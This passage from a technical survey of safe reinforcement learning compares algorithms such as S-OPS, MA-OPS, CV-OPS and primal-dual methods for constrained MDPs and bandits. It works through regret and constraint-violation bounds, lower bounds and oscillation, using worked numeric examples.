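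A learner can sometimes avoid the draw by blending the actions instead. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, consider linear bandits with a continuous range of actions, such as speeds. Their S-COLTS algorithm adds random noise to its estimates of rewards and costs and computes the best action for these altered estimates. It then moves this action towards a known safe one until the upper bound on its cost is within the limit. With the costs above, it would play the action one third of the way from the safe one to the risky one, at an expected cost of at most 10 in every round. This works only if the learner can take intermediate actions, which a robot choosing between two aisles cannot.

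### The price of a small margin

Rearranging the mixing rule gives

λ / (1 − λ) = (w − α) / d.

So for every episode with the promising policy, the learner plays on average (w − α)/d episodes with the safe one. In the example, this is 8/4 = 2. If the learner were guaranteed only that the safe policy costs at most 9.9, d would be 0.1 and the ratio would be 80. The learner would then run the promising policy in one episode out of 81 instead of one out of three, and would need 27 times as many episodes to collect the same data.

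A variant of the three-action problem shows the effect on regret. Work now costs exactly 0.5, so always playing it is allowed, and it earns 1 per episode. Idle, the known safe policy, costs 0.49, leaving a margin of 0.01. If the averages are again exact, the pessimistic cost of Work is 0.5 + ξ, and the learner plays Idle 100ξ times as often as Work. Even after 10,000 observations of Work, it still plays Idle about three times as often. Over a million episodes, the learner plays Work about 545,000 times, so its regret is about 455,000. If Idle cost 0, the margin would be 0.5 and regret would be only about 12,200.

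The general rate follows from the same ratio. Over N runs of the promising policy, the excesses w − α add up to order √N, because the half-widths shrink as 1/√N. Dividing by d gives on the order of √T/d episodes with the safe policy. Zuo and Stradi prove that the regret of S-OPS is at most of order

(H²/d)·S·√(AT) + (H/d)·S³A,

up to logarithms, where S again counts a location once for every step at which the robot can be there.

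For margins below 1, the original analysis by Stradi and colleagues gave the weaker rate √T/d². It added up the uncertainty about the promising policy over all episodes, including those in which the learner played the safe policy and learned nothing about the promising one. Since the learner may run the promising policy in as few as d/H of the episodes, this added a second factor of H/d. Zuo and Stradi instead weight the uncertainty by 1 − λ, the probability that the learner runs the promising policy and collects data on it. This weight comes directly from the mixing rule, since λ·d is at most (1 − λ)(w − α).

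When rewards change, a small margin also makes the learner's reward estimates noisy. The learner has to estimate the promising policy's rewards from the few episodes in which it runs that policy. If it runs that policy once in 81 episodes, each observation may have to count about 81 times. The proof limits this effect to a factor of order H/d as well.

### When the safe policy already earns a good reward

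These bounds count every episode with the safe policy as a large loss, but a safe policy may be nearly as good as the best one. If Idle earned 0.98 in the last example, its 455,000 episodes would add only about 9,100 to the regret.

Gangrade and Saligrama take this into account for linear bandits with fixed reward distributions. Let Δ be the amount by which the safe action's expected reward is below that of the best allowed action. S-COLTS has zero violation with high probability, and its regret is of order

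(1 + Δ/d)·√(F³T)

for F features, up to logarithms. With Δ = 0.02 and d = 0.01, the factor in front is 3. If Δ were 1, it would be 101. A small margin is therefore expensive only if the safe action also earns much less than the best one.

If rewards change arbitrarily, Δ changes from one episode to the next. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, study bandits of this kind. Their algorithm, SOLB, mixes a promising strategy with a known safe one, and its regret bound has two parts. Leaving out the margin and other constants, they are

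√(Σ_t Δ_t²) and √(Σ_t (1 − r_t)),

where Δ_t is the difference in reward between the best allowed strategy and the safe one in episode t, and r_t is the reward of the best allowed strategy. Suppose the two strategies earn the same reward in all but 10,000 of a million episodes. The part that depends on Δ_t is then at most 100, compared with 1,000 if they differed by 1 every time. If the best strategy also earns nearly the maximum in most episodes, the other part is small too. Genalti and colleagues prove a lower bound to show that both parts are necessary.

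Their main analysis assumes that the learner knows the strategy with the largest margin and its exact costs, so d equals ρ. A learner with a less safe starting policy would first have to find a safer one.

### MA-OPS: a safe search for a larger margin

Suppose that, in the variant where Idle costs 0.49, Decoy costs 0 and the learner does not know Decoy's cost. The Slater margin is then 0.5, fifty times the initial margin. An S-OPS learner that knows the rewards has no reason to try Decoy, because Decoy earns nothing. Decoy would still be a much better policy than Idle to mix with Work, because it leaves far more room for Work's uncertain cost.

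MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), the algorithm that Zuo and Stradi propose, begins by looking for such a policy and ignores rewards while it does so:

1. It finds the policy with the largest margin under optimistic estimates of costs and transitions. Call this estimated margin ρ̂. As long as the confidence intervals hold, ρ̂ is at least ρ.
2. If d is at least ρ̂/2, it keeps the known safe policy and ends the search.
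3. Otherwise, it computes an upper bound w on the cost of the candidate from step 1. If the guaranteed margin α − w is at least ρ̂/2, it adopts the candidate as its new safe policy and ends the search.
4. If not, it mixes the candidate with the known safe policy by the S-OPS rule until it has run the candidate once. It then updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

For the remaining episodes, it runs S-OPS with the policy it has adopted. Since ρ̂ is at least ρ, that policy has a guaranteed margin of at least ρ/2. The mixing rule keeps every episode of the search within the expected-cost limit. (CV-OPS, an earlier algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, searches without any known safe policy and allows violations while it does.)

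The length of the search depends on the gap between the candidate's optimistic and guaranteed margins. Whenever the search continues, the guaranteed margin is below ρ̂/2, so the gap is more than ρ/2. Over n candidate runs, the gaps therefore add up to more than nρ/2, but to at most order √n, because they come from confidence intervals that shrink with each run. It follows that n is at most of order 1/ρ² and the gaps add up to at most order 1/ρ. Before each candidate run, the learner plays the safe policy (w − α)/d times on average, or not at all if w is below α. This number is at most the gap divided by d, so the whole search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes.

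The wait gets shorter as the learner becomes more certain about its candidates. This saves a factor of ρ compared with multiplying the 1/ρ² runs by the longest possible wait, H/d, which gives order 1/(dρ²).

In the variant with Decoy, using the same half-widths as before, the search takes about 3,600 episodes. The learner tries a candidate in about 390 of them and plays Idle, the known safe policy, in the rest. The search returns Decoy, with a guarantee that its cost is at most 0.167. The learner then mixes Work with Decoy, which adds about 18,300 to the regret. The total regret is about 22,000, compared with 455,000 for S-OPS started from Idle.

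With high probability, the regret of MA-OPS is at most of order

(H²/ρ)·S·√(AT) + H²·S³A/(dρ),

up to logarithms, and no episode violates the constraints. Leaving out everything except T, d and ρ, this is √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), where S-OPS has √T/d. For T = 1,000,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, S-OPS has 100,000 and MA-OPS has 2,000 + 200 = 2,200, a reduction by a factor of 45.

The other factors matter in larger problems. With 200 states, 20 steps, two actions and the same margins, the search term of the MA-OPS bound is about 1.3 trillion. The MA-OPS bound falls below the S-OPS bound only after about 13 billion episodes, when both still exceed the most a learner could lose. These are worst-case figures, and the search may be much faster in practice, but Zuo and Stradi report no experiments.

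### Why no learner can avoid the Slater margin

Stradi and colleagues use two nearly identical problems to prove that √T/ρ is unavoidable. Each problem has one state, two actions and a cost threshold of 0.5. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.5 − ρ. The risky action has reward 0.5, and its cost is 0.5 in one problem and 0.5 + ε in the other. They choose ε = √(2/T)/4, which is about 0.00035 for a million episodes. This difference is comparable to the random error in an average of T observations, so the learner cannot reliably tell which problem it faces.

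It therefore has to act as if Risky's cost were 0.5 + ε, which is over the limit, and play Safe with a probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ). With ρ = 0.01, this is 3.4%, or about 34,000 episodes out of a million. If Risky's cost is in fact 0.5, each of these Safe episodes adds 0.5 to the regret, for a total of about 17,000. With ρ = 0.5, one Safe episode offsets far more Risky episodes, and regret is about 350.

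The argument applies to every learner whose total violation stays below order √T, not only those with zero violation. It does not apply to SV-OPS, because SV-OPS's violation is allowed to reach that order. A learner that always plays Risky has no regret in either problem, and its violation over a million episodes is at most about 350.

For learners with zero violation, a small initial margin d also makes some regret unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that regret in bandits with fixed reward distributions is at least of the order of √T or 1/d², whichever is larger. A 2025 journal article by Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett has a term of order (1 − r)/d², where r is the mean reward of the known safe action. This term shrinks as r approaches the maximum, because playing the safe action then loses little reward. However, in the problem used to derive the term, the known safe action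 also has the largest margin, so the result does not separate the effects of d and ρ.

Zuo and Stradi separate them with another pair of problems. The threshold is again 0.5, and the known safe action, Idle, has reward 0 and cost 0.5 − d. Two other actions, Left and Right, both have reward 1. One has cost 0.5 − ρ and the other 0.5 + 2ρ, but the learner does not know which is which.

When d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, Idle costs 0.49, and Left and Right cost 0.4 and 0.7 in one order or the other. Until the learner has enough evidence to tell which order is right, it needs a policy that is safe in both cases. It does best to split its non-Idle plays equally between Left and Right, which cost 0.55 on average. That is 0.06 more than Idle, and Idle is only 0.01 below the safety limit, so the learner can play Left and Right with a combined probability of at most 0.01/0.06 = 1/6. If d were 0.001, the maximum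 would be 1/51.

Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1/ρ² observations. The learner gets at most about 2d/ρ of them per episode, so it has to wait on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, and it loses at least 2/3 in each one. Zuo and Stradi combine this with a three-action version of the √T/ρ argument. For ρ up to 1/8 and T of at least 1/(dρ), they prove that every learner with zero violation has regret of at least order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) in some problem with these margins. This matches the upper bound for MA-OPS in its dependence on T, d and ρ, apart from logarithms. The constants in the proof are small, so the theorem is informative about the rate but not about the actual loss. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the lower bound on regret from the waiting argument alone is below 1.

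### When the initial margin tends to zero

The table shows how the two rates change as the initial margin shrinks, for T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.5, with constants and logarithms left out. A one-step learner can lose at most 1,000,000, so values above that are not useful bounds.

| Initial margin d | S-OPS: √T/d | MA-OPS: √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,020 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
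| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.0001 | more than 1,000,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.00001 | more than 1,000,000 | 202,000 |
| 0.000001 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 |

S-OPS loses its guarantee once d falls to about 1/√T, while MA-OPS keeps one until d falls to about 1/(ρT). When d is below 1/(ρT), the run ends before the search is finished.

For any fixed positive margin, regret is sublinear, because the search takes a fixed number of episodes and T eventually exceeds it. But no bound can be sublinear for all margins at once, because for every run length T, a margin of 1/(ρT) makes the lower bound proportional to T, even if a much safer policy exists. At d = 0, the search never ends. The mixing rule gives the safe policy a probability of 1 whenever w exceeds α, and the learner has linear regret, as in the missing-margin example with Idle and Work.

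### What remains open when rewards have a fixed distribution

The rate √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) is also right for fixed reward distributions, up to logarithms. The lower bounds of Stradi and colleagues and of Zuo and Stradi apply because their hard problems have constant rewards, which are a special case of a fixed distribution. The upper bound for MA-OPS applies because it covers rewards that change arbitrarily, and comparing expected instead of realised rewards adds at most order H√T. These later results close most of the large gap between Pacchiano's lower bound of √T or 1/d² and the √T/d that OptPess-LP and DOPE+ guarantee.

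This largely answers the question Kitamura and colleagues left open in 2025, whether a better algorithm could remove 1/d from the leading term. With finitely many states, an algorithm can replace 1/d with 1/ρ but cannot do better. MA-OPS solves linear programs over all states and actions, so the question remains open for linear CMDPs with very large state spaces.

The best dependence on S, A and H is also unknown, because the hard problems have a single step and at most three actions. MA-OPS may not be the best choice in this respect when reward distributions are fixed. If S counts each location only once, the leading term for MA-OPS is H³·S·√(AT)/ρ, while the one for DOPE+ is H^2.5·S·√(AT)/d. The search does not use rewards, so a learner could presumably switch to DOPE+ afterwards and save a factor of √H, but Zuo and Stradi analyse the search only with S-OPS.

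A larger margin does not always reduce regret, either. If Idle earns 0.98 in the variant with Decoy, S-OPS started from Idle has a regret of about 9,100. MA-OPS switches from Idle to Decoy, which has the larger margin but earns nothing, and its regret is about 18,700. An ideal learner would weigh a policy's lost reward against its margin. Gangrade and Saligrama have a result of this kind for linear bandits with violation of order √T. For long runs, the regret bound of their E-COLTS algorithm contains the smallest value of 1 + Δ/margin over all actions, and the algorithm does not need to be given the action that attains it. The lower bound of Zuo and Stradi does not rule out a similar result for zero violation, because in their hard problems the known safe action earns far less than the best one.

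## No safe policy known: an impossibility result and a short search

S-OPS and MA-OPS start from a known safe policy that stays within the limit by a margin. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves that without such a policy, any learner that stays within the limit in every round with high probability has linear regret in general. Stradi and colleagues cite this result and point out that it holds even for simple bandits with fixed distributions. For learners without a known safe policy, they propose CV-OPS, which exceeds the limit for a while at the start to find one.

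### Why a safe learner needs slack

Without Idle, the problem from the previous section leaves only Left and Right. One action costs 0.4 and the other 0.7, the threshold is 0.5, and the learner does not know which action is which. It has no data before the first episode, so it must choose its first policy the same way in both cases. A safe policy must play Left with probability at least 2/3 if Left costs 0.4, and at most 1/3 if Right does, so no policy is safe in both cases. Picking the policy at random does not help, because in at least one of the two cases the learner will start with an unsafe policy at least half of the time. Zero violation is therefore impossible here, however much regret the learner accepts.

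A known safe policy gives the learner something safe to play in the first episode, but the learner also needs slack to make progress. Suppose the learner knows that Idle earns 0 and costs exactly 0.5, which is the limit. Work earns 1 and costs either 0.5 or 0.6. If Work costs 0.6, every policy that plays it with positive probability breaks the limit, because Idle has no slack to offset the excess. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner with zero violation must then play only Idle for the whole run. Idle produces the same data whether Work costs 0.5 or 0.6, so the learner behaves the same way if Work costs 0.5. In that case it could have played Work in every episode, and its regret is T.

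The pessimistic explore-first learner got stuck on this same missing-margin problem. The argument does not depend on how the learner estimates costs, so every learner with zero violation gets stuck. If Idle cost 0.49 instead, a learner could safely play Work with probability 0.01/0.11 = 1/11 and would soon learn its cost.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a general version of this result. Suppose the learner starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe, and even if it knew the exact cost of every action in the set, each action outside might still be unsafe. A safe learner then never leaves the set. If every action in the set has a reward at least c below that of the best safe action, regret is at least c·T. In the example, the set contains only Idle, and c = 1. If Idle instead costs 0.49, the set also contains mixtures that play Work with probability at most 1/11.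 The learner can infer the cost of Work from the costs of these mixtures, so the theorem no longer applies.

Bernasconi and colleagues study problems in which each round leads the learner through a tree of its own decisions and random events, such as a game against an opponent whose habits the learner has to discover. Let d be the slack of the known safe strategy. In their results, a learner that has to be safe in every round has regret of order T if d = 0 and of order √T/d if d is positive. If the learner only has to keep its total violation sublinear, they obtain order √T for both regret and violation, whatever the value of d.

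### How CV-OPS finds a safe policy

A learner that knows no safe policy must violate the constraints to some extent. SV-OPS spreads its violations over the whole run, with a total of order √T. CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search) confines them to an initial search whose length is bounded independently of T. CV-OPS assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with slack, so that the Slater margin ρ is positive, but the learner does not need to know that policy or ρ.

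During the search, the learner ignores rewards and runs two algorithms against each other. In each episode:

1. The policy algorithm picks a policy, and the constraint algorithm gives each constraint a weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. The learner plays the policy and observes the costs along its path.
3. The policy algorithm receives the weighted sum of the excesses over the thresholds as its loss, so it moves towards policies that keep the heavily weighted costs low.
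4. The constraint algorithm moves weight towards the constraint with the largest excess.

Both are no-regret algorithms, which means their average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. The policy algorithm must handle changing losses because the weights change from episode to episode, even though the costs have a fixed distribution. With a single constraint, the weight is always 1 and the search minimises cost.

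The search is harder with several constraints, because every obvious candidate may violate at least one of them. Suppose the warehouse robot also has a limit on battery use. The back aisle is 0.2 below the collision limit but, because it is longer, 0.1 above the battery limit. The main aisle is 0.4 above the collision limit and 0.5 below the battery limit. Neither route is safe on its own, but a policy that takes the main aisle on one run in four stays below both limits by 0.05 on average, the largest margin possible. While the robot mostly uses the back aisle, the constraint algorithm moves weight to battery use, which makes the main aisle more attractive to the policy algorithm. If the robot then uses the main aisle too often, the constraint algorithm moves weight back to collisions. Over many runs, the average cost falls below both limits.

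The learner keeps track of its total slack. For each constraint, it adds up the threshold minus the observed cost over all t episodes so far, and M_t is the smallest of these totals. The search ends as soon as

M_t ≥ 2C_P·√(t ln t) + 2C_D·√t + 8H·√(2t ln(1/δ)).

C_P and C_D are the constants in the regret bounds of the policy algorithm and the constraint algorithm, respectively. The last term accounts for random variation in the observed costs.

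The safest policy would build up an expected slack of at least ρt on every constraint. M_t falls short of ρt by at most C_P·√(t ln t) + C_D·√t from the two regret bounds, plus 2H·√(2t ln(1/δ)) from chance. M_t therefore grows almost in proportion to t in the long run. The right-hand side of the stopping rule grows only slightly faster than √t, so M_t eventually exceeds it.

When the search stops, M_t is at least twice the largest possible shortfall, and hence at least two thirds of ρt. The learner then subtracts a further allowance for luck and computes its guaranteed margin:

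ρ̂ = M_t/t − 2H·√(2 ln(1/δ)/t).

Stradi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ρ̂ is at least ρ/2 and no larger than the true margin of the policy the learner adopts.

This policy is the average of all the policies played during the search. In each episode where the learner uses it, the learner picks one of those policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. If the learner picked only once, the robot might be stuck with the main aisle forever. The learner uses S-OPS for the rest of the run, with the average policy as its known safe policy and α − ρ̂ as the guaranteed cost.

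### The bounds

After the search, S-OPS adds no violation, and no episode of the search can exceed a threshold by more than H. The total hard violation is therefore at most H times the length of the search. Stradi and colleagues bound this length by K⁴/ρ⁴, where

K = 3C_P + 3C_D + 10H·√(2 ln(1/δ)) + H.

With high probability, hard violation is then at most of order H·K⁴/ρ⁴, and

Regret ≤ O( H³·S·√(A·T·ln(TSAm/δ)) / min{ρ, ρ²} + H·K⁴/ρ⁴ ).

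Only the regret from S-OPS grows with T. Zuo and Stradi's analysis of S-OPS tightens the bound on this regret to order (H²/ρ)·S·√(AT), up to logarithms, because S-OPS starts here with a guaranteed margin of at least ρ/2. Their analysis also applies when the learner has only an upper bound on the cost of its safe policy, as it does after this search, whereas the original analysis assumed that the learner knew the exact cost.

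### How large the constant is

The theorem's bound on the length of the search multiplies 1/ρ⁴ by K⁴. In a problem with one step and one constraint, with δ = 0.01, C_P = 1 and C_D = 0, K is about 34 and K⁴ is about 1.4 million. With ρ = 0.1, 1/ρ⁴ is 10,000, so the bound is about 14 billion episodes, far longer than a run of a million episodes.

Most of this comes from a single step in the proof. Stradi and colleagues first show that the search can continue only as long as

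ρt ≤ 3C_P·√(t ln t) + 3C_D·√t + 10H·√(2t ln(1/δ)) + H.

They then replace √(t ln t), √t and the constant H with multiples of t^(3/4), which makes the inequality easy to solve but leads to the fourth power. They remark that the bound would be of order 1/ρ² if the policy algorithm had a regret bound without the logarithm. Even with the logarithm, solving the inequality numerically gives much shorter searches:

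| Slater margin ρ | 1/ρ⁴ | Bound in the theorem, K⁴/ρ⁴ | Inequality solved directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 22 million | 6,150 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 14 billion | 166,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 139 trillion | 18 million |

Even by the more favourable calculation, the search may take an entire run of a million episodes when ρ = 0.01. The learner ignores rewards during the search, so its regret may be proportional to T. If ρ = 0, there is no slack to find, and the search may never end. SV-OPS is the better choice in these cases because its bounds do not depend on ρ.

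The theorem also overstates the violation, because it counts every episode of the search as exceeding the limit by H. With a single constraint, the policy algorithm only minimises cost, so it increasingly plays policies that are within the limit. An episode's excess over the limit is at most its excess over the cost of the safest policy, and the algorithm's regret bound limits the sum of these excesses over the safest policy's cost. For ρ = 0.1 and 166,000 episodes, this sum is at most about 2,650, including an allowance for random variation. In general, it is of order 1/ρ, up to logarithmic factors.

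Without a known safe policy, no learner can guarantee that its total excess over the cost limit stays below order 1/ρ. If Left and Right have costs 0.5 − ρ and 0.5 + 2ρ in an unknown order, the learner again needs on the order of 1/ρ² episodes to find out which is which. Until then, every policy exceeds the limit by at least ρ/2 per episode, averaged over the two possible orders, which adds up to order 1/ρ.

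With several constraints, the search of CV-OPS can cause more violation than this. If the robot plays the main aisle on one run in four during its search, each of these runs exceeds the collision limit by 0.4. Hard violation then grows by 0.1 per run on average until the search ends, although the average policy is safe. The search in MA-OPS might avoid this, because it considers all the constraints at once when it computes each candidate and could produce the one-in-four mixture as a single policy. If a learner without a known safe policy played these candidates, the calculation from the previous section would still give about 1/ρ² runs with a total excess of order 1/ρ, leaving out logarithms and factors of S, A and H.

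### One safe policy or the whole safe set

Like the naive approach, CV-OPS explores first and pursues reward afterwards, and the length of its exploration phase does not depend on T. A fixed-length phase led to linear regret for the naive learner. CV-OPS avoids this because it needs much less information from the phase.

Suppose the learner in the three-action problem does not know the cost of Idle. To show that Idle has at least half of its 0.5 margin, the learner needs a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.25. With the interval used for the explore-first learner, that takes 43 observations of Idle if the observed average is exactly 0. The best allowed policy costs exactly the limit of 0.5, so no finite amount of data can certify it. An explore-then-commit learner can only get close to it. To lose no more than 0.001 per episode, it needs about 1.6 million observations of Work, and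 halving that loss takes four times as many. It therefore has to explore longer as T increases. For the same reason, the regret bound of Safe-LUCB, a bandit algorithm by Amani and colleagues, rises from √T to T^(2/3) when the best action lies on the limit.

CV-OPS would also have linear regret if it stopped learning after the search, because the policy it finds may earn almost no reward. It uses this policy only to offset the risk of other policies. S-OPS keeps observing the cost of Work, so it can use Work more as its estimates improve. If the search errs and ρ̂ is only half of ρ, the leading term of the regret bound doubles, but regret still grows as √T.

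In the three-action problem, suppose the search takes 6,150 episodes and returns a policy that earns nothing and has a guaranteed margin of 0.25. The search then adds about 3,800 to the regret, and S-OPS adds about 18,000 over a million episodes if it uses the same half-widths as before and the averages are exact. Hard violation is at most about 470, all of it from the search, compared with 4,900 for the optimistic learner. In a run of a billion episodes, the optimistic learner's violation would rise to about 180,000, while the bound for CV-OPS would stay at about 470.

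In some problems, the safest policy is also the best one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires every action the learner takes to have an expected reward of at least a given threshold, so the same quantity measures both reward and safety. The learner starts from a known safe action and combines it with exploratory ones to expand the set of actions it knows to be safe. Its regret is at most of order √T·log T. The best action is the furthest above the threshold, so the learner does not have to find the exact boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

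### When doing nothing is safe

Stradi and colleagues justify the assumption of a known safe policy by noting that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For example, an advertiser that places no bids spends nothing, and a robot that stays in its dock hits no shelves. If doing nothing has a cost of 0, like Idle in the three-action problem, its margin is the threshold α, the largest possible. The learner can then start S-OPS at once, and neither CV-OPS nor MA-OPS would find a safer policy.

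This stops working if the threshold is 0. A warehouse that allows no expected collisions can still leave its robot in the dock, but then the known safe policy has no slack. The robot could use a route only if it already knew that it never hits anything there, and its regret may be linear for the same reason as in the example with Idle and Work. A threshold of one expected collision in a thousand runs would give the safe policy some slack, though only 0.001.

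Doing nothing also fails if the constraints demand a minimum of service. Suppose the warehouse limits late deliveries as well as collisions. A robot that stays in its dock meets the collision limit with the largest possible margin, but it delivers every parcel late. Similarly, giving no anaesthetic is unsafe for a patient in surgery, and a drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors. The known safe policy then has to come from experience, such as a procedure that people already follow and whose average costs they have recorded. If there is no such record, the learner can search for a safe policy in a simulator, where violations do no harm. But the policy it finds is sure to keep some margin in the real system only if the simulator's errors in expected cost are smaller than the policy's margin in the simulator.

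## Penalties for violation: primal-dual learners

Before each episode, OptCMDP, SV-OPS, OptPess-LP and S-OPS solve a linear or convex program to choose a policy from a set defined by the cost estimates. Practitioners mostly use primal-dual methods, which need less computation. These methods give cost a penalty weight, raise the weight after violations, lower it after safe episodes, and train the policy to maximise reward minus weighted cost. Müller and colleagues attribute the methods' popularity to their low computational demands and their flexibility about how the learner represents its policy, which lets them scale to large problems.

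### A price on cost

If λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost, the learner maximises the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − α).

If the penalty λ per unit of cost is fixed, the problem has no constraints, and an action with reward r and cost c has a net reward of r − λc. The learner can again compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. With several constraints, each has its own λ.

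In the three-action problem, a policy that plays Work with probability p and Idle otherwise scores p(1 − 0.8λ) + 0.5λ, where λ is the penalty weight. The best choice is to always play Work when λ is below 1.25 and to always play Idle when it is above. At λ = 1.25, every mixture of the two scores 0.625, the reward of the best allowed policy, so 1.25 is the right weight. It is also the rate at which the attainable reward rises with the threshold, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 would add 0.0125. But no fixed weight leads the learner to the correct probability of 0.625, because even the right weight only makes it indifferent between all values of p.

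The designer does not know the right price, so the learner adjusts it after each episode:

λ_{t+1} = max{0, λ_t + η(C(π_t) − α)},

where η is the step size. It also moves the policy a little towards actions that do well at the current price:

π_{t+1}(a | s) is proportional to π_t(a | s)·exp(η·Q_t(s,a)).

Here Q_t(s,a) is the expected reward minus the cost times its penalty weight, summed from the current step to the end of the episode, if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π_t. A variant called the dual method computes the best policy for the current penalty weight in every episode, which takes more computing time.

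In an unknown CMDP, the learner uses optimistic estimates of rewards and costs in both updates. Efroni and colleagues analysed such learners for finitely many states. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses one for problems with F features and possibly infinitely many states. Its regret and soft violation are both of order F·H³·√T, up to logarithms. The learner caps the penalty per unit of violation (the dual variable) at 2H/ρ. This cap is high enough because the optimal penalty is at most the reward difference between the best allowed policy and the safest policy, divided by ρ. In the three-action problem, this bound is 0.625/0.5 = 1.25, which equals the optimal penalty.

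Each update raises the multiplier λ by η for each unit of excess cost and lowers it by at most η for each unit of slack, so soft violation after T episodes is at most λ_{T+1}/η. If the multiplier stays bounded and η is of order 1/√T, soft violation is at most of order √T.

### Oscillation

Suppose a learner uses the dual method in the three-action problem with η = 0.001, and knows all rewards and costs exactly. The price starts at 0 and rises by 0.0003 after each episode with Work. It passes 1.25 after 4,167 episodes, and the learner switches to Idle. One episode of Idle lowers the price by 0.0005, which takes it back below 1.25, so the learner returns to Work. From then on it repeats a cycle of eight episodes:

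| Action | Episodes per cycle | Regret per episode | Expected cost minus α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | −0.375 | +0.3 |
| Idle | 3 | +0.625 | −0.5 |
| Total per cycle | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each cycle adds 1.5 to hard violation and nothing to regret or soft violation. After a million episodes, regret is about −1,560 and soft violation is 1,250, both from the period when the dual variable was first rising. Hard violation is about 188,000, compared with 300,000 for a learner that ignores the limit. Hard violation grows linearly even though the learner has nothing left to learn about the problem.

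This learner plays Work in 62.5% of episodes, just as the best allowed policy does, and only the order differs. In a one-step problem with such short cycles, the order arguably matters little. Gradual policy updates, however, make the cycles much longer, because the policy takes time to respond to a high price, and by the time it has become cautious, the price is far too high. If the learner chooses between Work and Idle in the same problem, with the same step size, its probability of playing Work swings between about 0.11 and 0.98, while the price swings between 0 and 2.5. One full swing takes about 20,000 episodes. The learner exceeds the limit for some 11,000 episodes in a row, then stays within it for almost 9,000. If it were controlling anaesthesia, 11,000 consecutive patients would bear too much risk, offset by lower risk than the limit requires for the next 9,000. Hard violation over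 a million episodes is about 126,000.

A smaller step size doesn't solve the problem, because it slows the swings without making them narrower. Müller and colleagues saw this in simulations.

The method raises the penalty after a violation to prevent further violations. A bound on soft violation cannot show whether this works, because the over-cautious episodes that follow offset the violations in the total. If hard violation is at most 1,000 after a million episodes, then at most 10,000 episodes can have exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. Soft violation can be zero even if 625,000 of the million episodes each exceed the limit by 0.3.

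The average of the learner's policies approaches the best allowed policy, so the learner could store them all and draw one at random for each future episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may violate it badly. Practitioners normally deploy the final policy instead, but it may come from any point in the oscillation.

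### A shrinking margin: OptPess-PrimalDual

Liu and colleagues proposed OptPess-PrimalDual alongside OptPess-LP, for learners that have no known safe policy. The designer must still know a cost c⁰ < α that some policy attains, but need not know which policy. Write d for α − c⁰. In episode t, the learner aims for a threshold of α − ε_t instead of α, where the margin ε_t shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The price update becomes

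λ_{t+1} = max{0, λ_t + Ĉ_t(π_t) + ε_t − α},

where Ĉ_t is the optimistic estimate of expected cost. The learner then plays the best policy for optimistic rewards and costs at a price of λ/(d·H·√t), which it can compute backwards without a linear program.

Summing the updates to λ shows that soft violation is at most the total error of the cost estimates, plus the final λ, minus the sum of all margins. The first two grow as √T up to logarithms, and Liu and colleagues choose the margins so that the sum of the margins grows at least as fast. This leaves a constant, which comes from the early episodes, when the margin ε_t is larger than d/2 and there may be no policy that meets the stricter threshold. This phase lasts on the order of H⁴S³A/d² episodes, up to logarithms. For the example with 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and d = 2, that is 160 billion episodes. The regret bound has the same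 leading term as for OptPess-LP.

The margins offset violations but do not stop the oscillation. Suppose again that the learner knows all rewards and costs in the three-action problem, and uses the published margins with c⁰ = 0 and δ = 0.01. The first margin is about 28, so the price rises sharply after one episode with Work, and the learner plays Idle for about the next 22,000 episodes. After that, it switches between Idle and Work. Over a million episodes it plays Work about 523,000 times, and its regret is about 102,000. Its total cost is well below the allowance, so soft violation is zero, but hard violation is about 157,000. CV-OPS keeps even hard violation below a constant and does not need to know c⁰, although it must solve a convex program in each episode after its search.

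### Damping the swings

Efroni and colleagues had left open whether an efficient primal-dual learner could keep hard violation sublinear. Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer in 2024. They also bound strong regret, which counts only episodes that earn less than the best allowed policy. Their learner adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ·(entropy of π + λ²/2).

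Entropy measures how random a policy is, so the first term rewards the learner for not settling on one action too quickly. The learner minimises over λ, so the other term discourages high prices. With these terms, the problem has a single solution that attracts both the policy and the price, and the swings die down. Only the price update needs an extra factor:

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(C(π_t) − α),

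kept between 0 and a maximum λ_max. The policy update has the same form as before, with the entropy term included in Q_t.

The damping biases the learner toward violating the limit. The factor 1 − ητ lowers the multiplier λ in every episode, so λ can stay constant only if the policy exceeds the limit by τλ. In the three-action problem with τ = 0.01, the learner settles at a probability of 0.641 for Work and violates the limit by about 0.012 in each episode. A smaller τ reduces this violation but makes the swings last longer, so τ has to shrink as T grows.

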